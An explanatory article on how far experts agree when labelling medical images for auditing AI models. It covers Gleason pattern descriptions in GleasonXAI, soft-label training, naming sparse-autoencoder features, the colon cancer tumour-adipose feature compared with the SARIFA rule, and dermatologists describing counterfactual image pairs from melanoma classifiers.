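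Uncertain answers also make expertise harder to recognise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If specialists split evenly between two diagnoses and the researchers pick one as correct, another specialist will match it about half the time, as would someone choosing between the two at random.

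Pressure to agree can also do harm. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict became more confident in it, and the argument that dissenters often have information that a consensus would lose. In their own procedure for classifying text, groups of three discussed each disputed case twice. Each person then answered privately and could choose "irresolvable" instead of a category.

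Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the difficult cases. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* discarded any eye on which all three graders chose different grades. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network*, which used the LIDC scans, excluded nodules with a middling median score for suspicion of cancer from its accuracy figures. Both choices are easy to defend, since it is hard to measure accuracy without a clear correct answer, but they make a model look better than it would on all the cases a clinic sees. An audit that dropped every feature with a disputed label would have the same bias.

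However, not all disagreement reflects real ambiguity. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why physicians differ when they assess AI systems' medical answers. Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, but the findings still suggest that a team should try giving its experts more examples and clearer instructions before deciding that a feature has no single meaning.

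The practical objection to Stutz and colleagues is that an auditor still has to approve a model, reject it or ask for more tests, and a soft label, which records the share of experts behind each answer, doesn't settle which to do. But experts often don't need to agree on everything. A doctor who can't tell a haemangioma from a melanoma in a photograph can still decide to examine the patient. Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 conditions into three levels of risk and found that the experts' answers became more certain, although many cases remained unclear.

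The same reasoning applies to features. An auditor may only want to know whether a classifier relies on tumour or on folds in the tissue. If pathologists are split between labelling a feature "cribriform glands" and "fused glands", the auditor can carry on, since both labels describe tumour. If they are split between "lymphocytes" and "small tumour cells", the auditor needs more evidence, but a majority vote would have hidden the disagreement that shows this.

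## Prostate cancer patterns: agreement falls as the description gets finer

Some audits require telling cribriform glands from fused ones, and experts may be much less reliable at such fine distinctions. Prostate cancer allows a direct test, because pathologists describe the same tissue at several levels of detail.

The Gleason system originally had five patterns of gland growth, but pathologists no longer use patterns 1 and 2 on needle biopsies, partly because they couldn't assign them consistently, according to *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma*. Three patterns remain:

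- Pattern 3: separate, well-formed glands.
- Pattern 4: glands that are poorly formed, fused, cribriform, or glomeruloid (with a tuft of cells inside, like the filtering units of a kidney).
- Pattern 5: tumour that barely forms glands, such as solid groups of cells, cords or single cells, or tumour with comedonecrosis.

Pathologists add two patterns to get a Gleason score, such as 3 + 4 = 7, which they convert to a Grade Group from 1 to 5.

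The grading rules used to count small, smooth cribriform glands as pattern 3 and large or irregular ones as pattern 4, but pathologists disagreed about which were which. All cribriform glands now count as pattern 4, a change that *Distinct Adverse Clinical Outcomes of Small and Large Cribriform Patterns* attributes to a wish for more consistent grading. Unlike the 3 mm rule for rectal nodules, this simpler rule has some medical support, because patients with cribriform glands tend to do worse.

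### One vocabulary with three levels

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) presents GleasonXAI, a system that marks Gleason patterns on an image and explains them in pathologists' own terms. To train it, the researchers recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience. One drafted a vocabulary, which nine participants then reviewed. Six outlined Gleason patterns, and the other 47 described the tissue in detail. The final data contain descriptions of 1,015 tissue cores (small discs of prostate tissue) by 42 of these 47, who worked in groups of three.

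The vocabulary divides the three patterns into nine "explanations", such as cribriform glands, and divides those into 32 "sub-explanations", such as a continuous sheet of cancer cells with several openings visible at low magnification. Readers outlined areas and labelled them with sub-explanations. The researchers derived the explanation and pattern from each sub-explanation, so all three levels come from the same answers.

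| | Patterns | Explanations | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa of the 14 groups | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Range of kappa for single categories | 0.23 to 1.00 | −0.05 to 0.86 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Pixels where at least two readers agree | 97.54% | 86.41% | 67.76% |
| Pixels where all three agree | 61.30% | 45.35% | 29.96% |

The Fleiss' kappas measure whether readers used the same categories anywhere on a core, while the pixel figures also depend on whether they agreed on the location. The means in the first row are calculated from the tables in the study's 2024 preprint, where kappa falls at both steps in all 14 groups. In those tables, the kappa for one group's explanations is −0.13, slightly below the published range.

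As with the rectal nodules, it is the change in kappa, not in raw agreement, that suggests the finer distinctions really were harder.

### What the readers already knew

The readers saw each core's Gleason score and an outline of the area that earlier graders had assigned to each pattern. They could disagree by choosing a description from another pattern, but seeing the earlier grades probably made them less likely to. The 0.77 for patterns therefore partly measures how often readers accepted an answer they had been given.

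The hint probably raised agreement on explanations too, because a reader who accepts that an area is pattern 4 has only three explanations to choose from instead of nine. But the hint should have helped most with the patterns, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.60 may exaggerate the effect of finer description. The fall from 0.60 to 0.32 is better evidence, because the hint gave neither the explanation nor the sub-explanation.

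That second fall may also have happened because many sub-explanations can be true at once. In the preprint's tables, kappa is 0.58 for single glands that are separate from each other, 0.06 for glands growing between benign ones, and 0.02 for well-formed, fairly uniform glands with evenly spaced openings. One group of glands could fit all three descriptions. Readers could select more than one, but if each selects only the one that seems most important, their choices may differ, which lowers kappa even though nobody has made a mistake.

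Readers used 29 of the 32 sub-explanations, and 20 of those have a kappa of 0.20 or less. Some of the disagreement is about which details to mention, so the low kappas are not enough to conclude that pathologists are bad at seeing them. Free-text feature labels have the same problem. If one expert writes "small dark nuclei" and another writes "tightly packed cells", a team could ask each of them whether the other label also fits before counting the difference as an error.

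### Which explanations readers share

Agreement varies widely even within one level. Averaged over the groups, kappa is 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. Calculated over all cores together, it is 0.71 and 0.53 for these two, but only 0.145 and 0.180 for the two worst explanations, single cells and compressed glands. (The article gives the lower value to single cells, while the preprint's table gives it to compressed glands.)

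For a rare finding, it can help to convert kappa into the chance that a second reader confirms what the first one reported. If readers report a finding on a share p of cores, that chance is:

chance of confirmation = p + kappa × (1 − p)

If readers report single cells on 5% of cores and kappa is 0.18, a second reader would confirm 22% of the first reader's reports (0.05 + 0.18 × 0.95). If they report individual glands on 45% of cores and kappa is 0.71, the second reader would confirm 84%.

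Rarity explains some of the low kappas but not all. Single cells, glomeruloid glands and comedonecrosis were the three rarest explanations, but readers agreed no better on compressed glands, which were more common. Kappa for comedonecrosis ranged from −0.05 in one group to 0.85 in another, which may reflect small numbers rather than a difference in skill. The rarest explanation appeared on only 57 cores, or about four per group, so one or two cores could change a group's kappa substantially.

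### How typical these figures are

Other studies of prostate grading report kappas from below 0.3 to above 0.9, so GleasonXAI's figures are hard to rank. Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), the same Grade Group assignments by pathologists gave a kappa of 0.80 with quadratic weights but 0.68 with linear weights, which count a two-grade difference only twice as heavily as a one-grade difference.

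The choice of cases can matter even more. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports quadratically weighted kappas of 0.57 to 0.67 for three pathologists on one set of samples, and 0.90 to 0.94 on another. Agreement was low in *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling*, where three pathologists gave the same Grade Group to 35% of biopsies, with an unweighted kappa of 0.29, but they seem to have graded only 20 biopsies.

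Specialist pathologists usually agree with each other more than generalists do. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, cite typical kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 for general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 for specialists. Before their own study, Articulate Pro, introduced an AI system into three English hospitals, the participating specialists reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 in a grading exercise.

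At two of the hospitals, the specialists recorded a diagnosis for 386 patients before seeing the AI's output, and another pathologist or an extra stain then helped to settle important differences. This changed the Grade Group of 19 patients. For ten of them, neither the first pathologist nor the AI had given the final grade. In one case, the pathologist first chose Grade Group 3, the AI gave 4, and the final grade was 2. The second pathologist could see both earlier answers, so even a reader who has seen other opinions may add a new one instead of choosing between them.

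The best comparison for finer patterns is a set of 60 images that 23 specialists labelled in 2016. This was a different study from the one in which a 23-expert panel often failed to agree on a grade. *Automated Detection of Cribriform Growth Patterns in Prostate Histology Images* (Ambrosini, Hollemans and colleagues, 2020) used these labels to test a detector for cribriform glands. The specialists' mean pairwise kappa was 0.62, compared with 0.43 for cribriform glands in GleasonXAI, even though the 2016 organisers had deliberately chosen difficult images. Agreement may have been higher because the glands in question were outlined, so specialists didn't have to search for them.

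The specialists also disagreed much more than the kappa of 0.62 suggests. None of them called anything cribriform in 30 of the 60 images, and those unanimous answers raise kappa. In 19 of the other 30, fewer than 60% of the panel called the pattern cribriform. The specialists rarely reached 80% agreement on fused glands and never did on ill-defined ones. GleasonXAI combines fused and poorly formed glands in one explanation, which probably helped its readers reach 0.53.

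Ambrosini and colleagues also tested whether pathologists' labels stay the same over time. Two pathologists had labelled 128 biopsies by consensus. More than a year later, they relabelled 657 patches where the detector's output had differed from their labels, without seeing either. They gave the same main label to 71% of the patches. They changed their label on 11 of 25 patches that they had originally called cribriform and the detector had missed.

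These patches aren't a fair sample, since a detector's output is more likely to differ from a label that is wrong or doubtful. But the pathologists could tell which of their labels were unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 4, their median confidence was 4 when they repeated a label and 2 when they changed it. A labelling team that records confidence would know which labels to recheck first.

### Training on the disagreement

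A model that marks patterns on an image usually needs one correct label per pixel. A majority vote gives no label for the 13.59% of tissue pixels where all three readers chose different explanations, and it discards the third reader's choice where only two agree. Mittmann and colleagues therefore trained GleasonXAI on soft labels. If two readers mark a pixel as cribriform and one marks it as poorly formed, its soft label is 2/3 cribriform and 1/3 poorly formed.

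Training then penalises the model for departing from those shares. With a common penalty called cross-entropy, the loss for this pixel is:

loss = −(2/3) × log(probability of cribriform) − (1/3) × log(probability of poorly formed)

The loss is smallest when the model gives the two explanations probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With a majority label, the loss would be smallest at 100% cribriform, so training would push the model towards full confidence even though the readers disagreed.

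The researchers trained models on both kinds of label, using cross-entropy and a second penalty based on the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the areas marked by the model overlap with those marked by the readers. All the models in this table learned explanations, and the last column shows their scores after the researchers combined explanations into patterns.

| Penalty | Labels | Dice score on explanations | Dice score on patterns |
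|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Majority vote | 0.613 | 0.369 |
| Cross-entropy | Soft | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| Dice | Majority vote | 0.635 | 0.643 |
| Dice | Soft | 0.643 | 0.713 |

Soft labels helped very little on explanations and more on patterns. The Dice rows probably give a better idea of the benefit than the cross-entropy rows, where the gap is huge. Combining explanations into patterns should usually make the task easier, yet the majority-vote model in those rows did much worse, so something specific to that training method may have gone wrong.

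When the researchers trained models directly on patterns, which readers agree on more, soft and majority labels gave nearly the same scores. One of those models scored 0.736, above GleasonXAI's 0.713. The article's abstract compares GleasonXAI with a weaker pattern model that scored 0.691, so its conclusion that explanations don't reduce accuracy may be too strong.

Soft labels don't guarantee that a user will see a minority opinion. GleasonXAI gives some probability to comedonecrosis, which matters for a patient's outlook, but almost never ranks it first, so a map that shows only the top explanation rarely shows it. The Dice score doesn't capture minority opinions either, because it compares the top explanation with the majority vote. A soft label based on three readers is also a rough estimate, since one vote out of three could be a mistake or the view of a large minority of pathologists.

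### Naming features from the readers' outlines

Zafeiriou and colleagues named 69 of their SAE's features using outlines from these same readers. The SAE works on tissue squares about 32 micrometres across, with about 48 features active on a typical square. Each explanation has its own layer that predicts the readers' markings, and every feature passes through a gate in that layer. Training penalises open gates, and a feature gets the explanation's name if its gate ends up more than half open.

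Training adjusts the SAE and the gates together, so the features can shift to fit the pathologists' vocabulary. These names may be more accurate than the labels experts give to an ordinary SAE's features.

The researchers tested the names on 203 cores they had not used for naming. For each feature, they looked for the morphology that readers had marked unusually often where the feature was active. The table combines their results with the kappas from GleasonXAI. The AUC in the last column measures how well the named features together pick out squares that at least two readers marked, and guessing would give 0.5. These readers came from groups that had no part in the naming.

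| Morphology | Kappa between readers | Features with the name | Features for which it is the best match | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (well-formed) glands | 0.71 | 16 | 16 | 0.921 |
| Solid groups of cells | 0.55 | 12 | 3 | 0.943 |
| Cords | 0.53 | 15 | 14 | 0.949 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.53 | 17 | 10 | 0.759 |
| Cribriform glands | 0.43 | 24 | 20 | 0.899 |
| Comedonecrosis | 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 0.719 |
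| Glomeruloid glands | 0.33 | none | | |
| Single cells | 0.18 | none | | |
| Compressed glands | 0.15 | none | | |

Some features have more than one name, so the 69 features have 89 names in total. For 64 of the features, one of the names is the morphology that the feature matches best. But the other 25 names belong to features that match another morphology better. An auditor who looked up "solid groups" would find 12 features, nine of which match another morphology more closely.

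Agreement between readers only loosely predicts how well the named features work. Readers agreed equally well on cords and on poorly formed glands, but the AUC is 0.949 for cords and 0.759 for poorly formed glands. Cords may be easier for the underlying image model to distinguish.

The three morphologies without named features are those on which readers agreed least. Zafeiriou and colleagues left them out because each had no more than 1,362 squares marked by at least two readers, while every other morphology had at least 3,956. They describe this as a shortage of data, but the count depends on how often readers agree as well as how rare the morphology is. In GleasonXAI, about 88% to 95% of the pixels marked with these morphologies or comedonecrosis were marked by a single reader. More cores and a clearer definition of a compressed gland would both help.

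The names transfer fairly well to new tissue. On biopsy images from another hospital, the cribriform features separated patches with and without cribriform glands with an AUC of 0.849. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984, because the images came from only 21 patients. The AUC was 0.789 when only patches showing pattern 4 were compared, which meant separating cribriform glands from similar growth. On 101 new tissue cores, the features for pattern 5 had AUCs of 0.846 to 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists supplied the reference labels.

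When Zafeiriou and colleagues switched off the named features, the grading model's predictions fell by 98% for pattern 3, 49% for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5. For comparison, they switched off 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, matched to the named ones in number and in how often they were active. The largest fall from any of these sets was 15%.

About half of the pattern 4 predictions therefore remain unchanged without any of the named pattern 4 features. The researchers suggest that the model also relies on unnamed features, perhaps including some for glomeruloid glands. An audit of only the named features would miss that part of the evidence.

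Removing features also can't confirm that their names are right. Switching off the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 predictions, so the model clearly depends on them. But the experiment can't show that it uses them to detect comedonecrosis (dead tissue), because comedonecrosis is the best match for only one of the five, and most of them are also named after cords.

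## A colon cancer feature found by a model and taught to pathologists

Zafeiriou and colleagues could name only structures that pathologists had already outlined. Researchers at Google Health and the Medical University of Graz instead started from a model's predictions, looked for a tissue pattern that correlated with them, and tested whether people could learn to recognise it.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to estimate from tissue slides each patient's risk of dying from colorectal cancer. They didn't tell it which structures to look for. Nine standard facts about the patient and tumour, such as how deeply the tumour had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores. To find out what explained the rest, the researchers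 took these steps:

1. They ran 100,000 patches of tumour through a second model, which had learned from ordinary photographs to judge whether two images look alike. It turned each patch into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar patches.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the patches into 200 groups by placing 200 centre points among the lists and assigning each patch to the nearest one.
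3. For each patient, the researchers calculated what share of the tumour fell into each cluster.
4. They used those shares to predict the survival model's risk scores.

The shares explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in another. The survival model gave patches in cluster 72 an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. The share of a patient's tumour in cluster 72 also predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two sets, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the model.

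Cluster 72 is a group of patches that a separate model treats as alike, rather than a feature inside the survival model. A patch either belongs to it or doesn't. Naming the cluster still raises the same problem as naming an SAE feature, and answers can be checked against the algorithm's assignment of every patch to a cluster.

### How the cluster got its name

Two pathologists separately described ten of the clusters. For each cluster, they saw the 15 patches nearest its centre, all from different patients. They filled in a form on the amount of tumour, fat, connective tissue and immune cells, and added comments in their own words. Cluster 72 was described as small clumps of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells among a lot of fat, so the researchers called it the tumour adipose feature, or TAF (adipose tissue is fat).

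Patches near the centre of a cluster can mislead a labeller in the same way as top-activating examples. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked the published TAF patches for a stricter pattern, tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. All 25 of the most central patches showed it, compared with 16 of 25 random patches from the cluster and 63 of a further 100 random patches. Many of the others had a strip of connective tissue or inflammation between the tumour and the fat. In some, the apparent tumour cells were actually inflammation or small knots of nerve cells.

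A pathologist who saw only the central patches could reasonably have labelled the cluster "tumour cells touching fat", but that label would have been wrong for more than a third of the cluster.

### The test on 200 patches

The first test of whether people could recognise TAF had five participants. They studied 50 patches from the cluster, half from near its centre and half chosen at random. They then practised on 50 more and saw the algorithm's answers afterwards. The test used 200 new patches, 100 drawn at random from the cluster and 100 from the rest of the tumour tissue. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately kept patches that didn't fit the description.

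Two anatomic pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, matched the algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches. Three people who weren't anatomic pathologists matched it on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the 200 patches, more often than either agreed with the algorithm. Their agreement rate and error counts imply that both got the same 16 patches wrong. They made 45 errors in total (26 and 19). Thirteen of these were on the patches where they disagreed, since exactly one of them was wrong on each. The other 32 errors were on the 16 patches that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three (200 × 0.13 × 0.095 = 2.5).

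The pathologists therefore seem to have shared an idea of TAF that differed slightly from the cluster. Some of the 16 patches may have been cluster members with no tumour near the fat, which a pathologist would sensibly reject. A third pathologist would probably have rejected them too, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

The results suggest that familiarity with examples matters more for this task than medical expertise. Everyone had studied the same patches, and knowing how to diagnose cancer is little help in guessing which patches an algorithm included in the cluster. Expertise might even lower accuracy if a pathologist looks for tumour beside fat and the cluster also includes patches that only look similar.

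But five people are too few to establish this. The two pathologists ranked third and last in accuracy. If expertise made no difference, they would have a 20% chance of ranking that low or lower, because two of the ten possible pairs of ranks are at least that low. Even if they had taken the last two places, the chance would have been 10%.

All five people co-wrote the paper. The three who weren't anatomic pathologists included its first author, Ellery Wulczyn, who may have seen many more of these patches beforehand, and David Steiner, who appears among the board-certified pathologists in Reitsam and colleagues' paper. The study therefore didn't cleanly compare doctors with laypeople.

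Half the test patches were TAF, whereas an average cluster holds one patch in 200. Because TAF is rarer in ordinary tumour tissue, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the patches people call TAF there than they did in the test.

### Scoring whole cases

Recognising a pattern in a patch is easier than finding it on a slide and judging how much of it there is. In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested pathologists on the harder task in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, using 258 colon cancers from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists there, with 8 and 12 years' experience of gastrointestinal pathology, studied and discussed the published TAF patches, then practised on archived cases until they applied the same standard.

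For the study, the pathologists worked separately with ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored TAF in each case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread. They gave the same score in 72% of cases. When the researchers distinguished only between widespread TAF and everything else, agreement was 90% and kappa was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.80.

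The pathologists then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the agreed scores with survival. The table shows hazard ratios adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A hazard ratio of 1.55 means that patients in one group died at 1.55 times the rate of those in the other.

| TAF score | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
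| Multifocal or widespread, compared with less | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Unifocal, compared with none | 0.91 (0.46 to 1.78) | 0.62 (0.14 to 2.73) |
| Multifocal, compared with none | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.84) | 0.79 (0.23 to 2.74) |
| Widespread, compared with none | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The first row shows the planned main analysis. TAF predicted death from any cause, but its association with death from colorectal cancer was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Only 36 patients had died of the cancer, so the study had little power to detect an effect. The other rows suggest that only widespread TAF matters, though the estimates for smaller amounts are very uncertain.

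L'Imperio and colleagues argue that pathologists already agree on TAF as well as they do on markers used for years. They cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer inside blood or lymph vessels, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, in which single cells or tiny clumps break away at the tumour's edge. The comparison probably favours TAF, because the two TAF readers worked in the same department and had just practised together, while the other kappas come from different studies with different readers and cases.

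Pathologists can also agree on the older markers more than those kappas suggest. In *Interobserver variability of histopathological assessment in pT1 colorectal carcinoma*, Saez de Gordoa, Daca-Alvarez and colleagues had 20 pathologists read 70 early cancers after a pilot and a consensus meeting. They agreed on vessel invasion at least 90% of the time, about the same raw agreement as for widespread TAF. Raw agreement doesn't correct for chance, though, and vessel invasion may have been rare in these early cancers, which would make chance agreement high.

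### The same pattern with a simpler rule

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, noticed almost the same pattern during routine diagnosis and described it five months after the TAF paper, in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021). A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one place along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells with no reactive tissue in between.

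Two pathologists applied this rule to one slide per patient. Kappa was 0.87 in a group of 196 patients and 0.77 in another of 253. One pathologist timed 40 cases, which took an average of 21 seconds each.

These kappas are higher than TAF's 0.69, but in the second group the pathologists disagreed on 10% of cases, the same share as for widespread TAF. The kappa for that group is higher partly because SARIFA was more common there (31% of cases) than widespread TAF was in Monza (24%).

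Better evidence for the rule comes from other research groups. Three pathologists and five researchers in Finland assessed 30 tumours for *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025). Their average kappa was 0.80, so more than one well-practised pair seems able to apply the rule consistently. *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (Foersch, Harb and colleagues, 2025), a German study, reports a kappa of 0.917 between two pathologists on 150 cases.

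Even with a clear rule, Reitsam and colleagues' two reviewers sometimes disagreed, usually about whether a thin rim of connective tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Agreement can also be lower in another organ. *SARIFA Is Associated with Lymph Node Metastases in PT3 and PT4* reports a kappa of 0.701 in stomach cancer.

The evidence on survival is stronger for SARIFA than for TAF. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined results from several groups of patients with colorectal cancer. The hazard ratio was 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01, 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68, 4,545 patients). All the studies they included looked back at past cases, and Märkl helped to define SARIFA. But in *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis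 and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*, Lao, Tian and Guan (2026), who are outside that group, used many of the same studies and calculated a similar hazard ratio of 1.48 for death from any cause in colorectal cancer.

Direct contact may be the part of TAF that predicts survival. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF without direct contact in 45 of 138 SARIFA-negative cancers, and those patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the rest. It did tend to be slightly shorter, however, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

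But the SARIFA rule is a worse label for the model's cluster than the vaguer description. On the 200 test patches, it would have accepted 63 of the 100 from the cluster and none of the other 100. That is 163 correct answers (81.5%), fewer than any of the five people gave. A precise definition helps experts agree, but it can exclude inputs that the model groups together. A doctor estimating a patient's risk should probably prefer SARIFA, but an auditor who wants to know which patches fall into the cluster would do better with people who have studied examples of it.

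### One cluster out of 200

TAF was an unusually easy cluster to label. Wulczyn and Liu (2023) explain in the Google Research blog post *Learning from deep learning* that it stood out for both its high risk score and its distinct appearance. Choosing a cluster partly for its distinct appearance raises the expected accuracy, because the pattern is easier to recognise. Two groups independently found nearly the same pattern, which is good evidence that it is real but also suggests that it was easy for pathologists to notice.

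The other nine clusters that pathologists described look harder to recognise. They described cluster 44 as intermediate-grade tumour with irregular tubes, mature scar-like tissue and some areas of immune cells, and cluster 101 as mostly intermediate-grade tumour with irregular tubes and a little mature scar-like tissue. Someone given both descriptions and a new patch might struggle to choose between them. Cluster 122 helped to explain the risk scores, but its description starts with "out of focus regions", so it may partly reflect image quality rather than tissue.

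Wulczyn and colleagues tested people only on TAF, and gave them 100 patches to learn from. An expert who labels an SAE feature usually sees about ten examples and gets no feedback. The error rates of 4.5% to 13% in the patch test are therefore probably close to the lowest a labelling project could achieve. A test on clusters 44 and 101 would be more informative about a typical feature.

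## Dermatologists naming what drives skin-cancer classifiers

The pathologists who described TAF had to work out what a set of patches had in common. It may be easier to describe what differs between two versions of one image. A counterfactual image is a generated version of a real image, altered so that a model's prediction changes. If a classifier classifies a mole as benign in one version and malignant in the other, some difference between the two images should explain the change.

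DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five melanoma classifiers this way. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared in May 2023, and the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, in December. DeepDerm and ModelDerm are academic models, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. The audit explains each classifier's predictions rather than single features inside it, but it involves the same problem of putting into words what a model responds to.

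### Making the image pairs

The researchers used two image collections. ISIC contains dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary clinical photographs. For each classifier and collection, they trained a generator that takes a real image and a target score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant). Training rewards the generator when:

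- the classifier, which stays fixed, gives the new image a score near the target
- a second network, the discriminator, can't tell the new image from a real one
- the generator can turn the new image back into something close to the original.

The researchers then generated two versions of each image, with target scores of 0.05 and 0.95. Comparing two generated images is safer than comparing one with the original, because any blur or tint that the generator adds to every image will appear in both.

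An earlier form of this method could also change things that the classifier ignores. Its discriminator compared each new image with real images that had similar scores, so the generator could do better by copying anything typical of those images. To demonstrate this, DeGrave and colleagues used a classifier trained on images without a red dot in the corner, then added a dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The earlier method altered the dot, but their version, which compares new images with real images of any score, did not.

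One dot is a limited test, and the generator can still mix changes with different physical causes. In some image pairs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the generator had darkened the person's skin or dimmed the light.

### From free text to categories

Two board-certified dermatologists, both co-authors with six years' experience, first rejected images with visible artefacts. The researchers kept an original image only if its pairs for all five classifiers passed this check. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, or 960 pairs. Labelling 20 pairs took about half an hour, so labelling all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

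The dermatologists worked separately and saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma. They then listed the differences in the lesion, the background skin or the rest of the image, and noted which version showed more of each.

For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists typed answers in their own words. They and the researchers then grouped these answers into categories. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "prominence of skin grooves/dermatoglyphs". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from these categories or typed something new.

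The final lists, published in DeGrave's doctoral thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), have 45 entries for dermoscopic images and 67 for clinical ones. Entries were merged unevenly. The dermoscopic list combines the number and prominence of brown spots, while the clinical list separates the number of surrounding lesions from their prominence. The clinical list also has separate entries for skin texture, skin grooves, wrinkles and reticulation (a net-like pattern), and it includes darker background pigmentation twice, with slightly different punctuation.

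Merging the dermatologists' answers affects which attributes seem important, because the researchers ranked attributes by how often the dermatologists reported them. Suppose skin texture differs in 30% of pairs, and the experts call it grooves, wrinkles or reticulation equally often. Without merging, each name appears in 10% of pairs and ranks below an attribute reported in 15%. DeGrave acknowledges that there is no single correct way to merge the answers and that other experts might have chosen finer or coarser categories.

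The wording can also change after the merging. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report that Scanoma and ModelDerm associate more textured skin, such as skin grooves, with benign lesions. In the thesis, DeGrave attributes this to reticulation, but the accompanying chart still lists skin grooves, not reticulation, among ModelDerm's ten most common attributes. Anyone testing the finding by editing photographs would need to know which attribute is right.

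### What the dermatologists named

For every classifier and both kinds of image, the dermatologists most often named darker pigmentation of the lesion, and they reported it in most pairs. The darker version was usually the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never seen in training. The dermatologists also named other recognised signs of melanoma, such as more colours and atypical pigment networks (irregular meshes of pigmented lines).

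Some of the attributes in the background skin are harder to justify medically. Hair usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign" on dermoscopic images, but sometimes had the opposite effect on clinical photographs. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, told Stanford HAI that one classifier had wrongly associated hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma. A pink tint pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". Darker background skin was the dermatologists' second most common answer for clinical photographs and consistently pushed the classifiers towards melanoma, which is worrying if they are responding to skin tone.

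### How far the two dermatologists agreed

The preprint and thesis give no kappa for the attributes. The preprint reports only the two dermatologists' combined answers. In the thesis, DeGrave charts each dermatologist's results separately and finds that the two typically agreed on whether an attribute affected a classifier and in which direction, but not on how often it differed.

This is agreement about totals, which can hide disagreement about individual pairs. Suppose each dermatologist reports more hair in the benign image in 30 of 100 pairs. The chart would look the same whichever 30 pairs each of them picked. If they picked the same 30, kappa is 1. If they picked none in common, they agree only on the 40 pairs where neither reported more hair in the benign image. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = −0.43.

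Totals across pairs may be enough to show what sways a classifier, because mistakes on individual pairs partly cancel out. The dermatologists didn't know which image was the benign version and which the malignant, so differences they only imagined should have been split fairly evenly between the two. But they had just chosen the image that looked more like melanoma, and may have expected to find textbook signs of it there. That expectation could have led both dermatologists to report the same direction for attributes such as the number of colours. It is less likely to explain what they reported about hair or a pink tint.

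After the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists also chose from a list that included each other's terms. This probably raised agreement on wording, and may have prompted each to look for things only the other had noticed.

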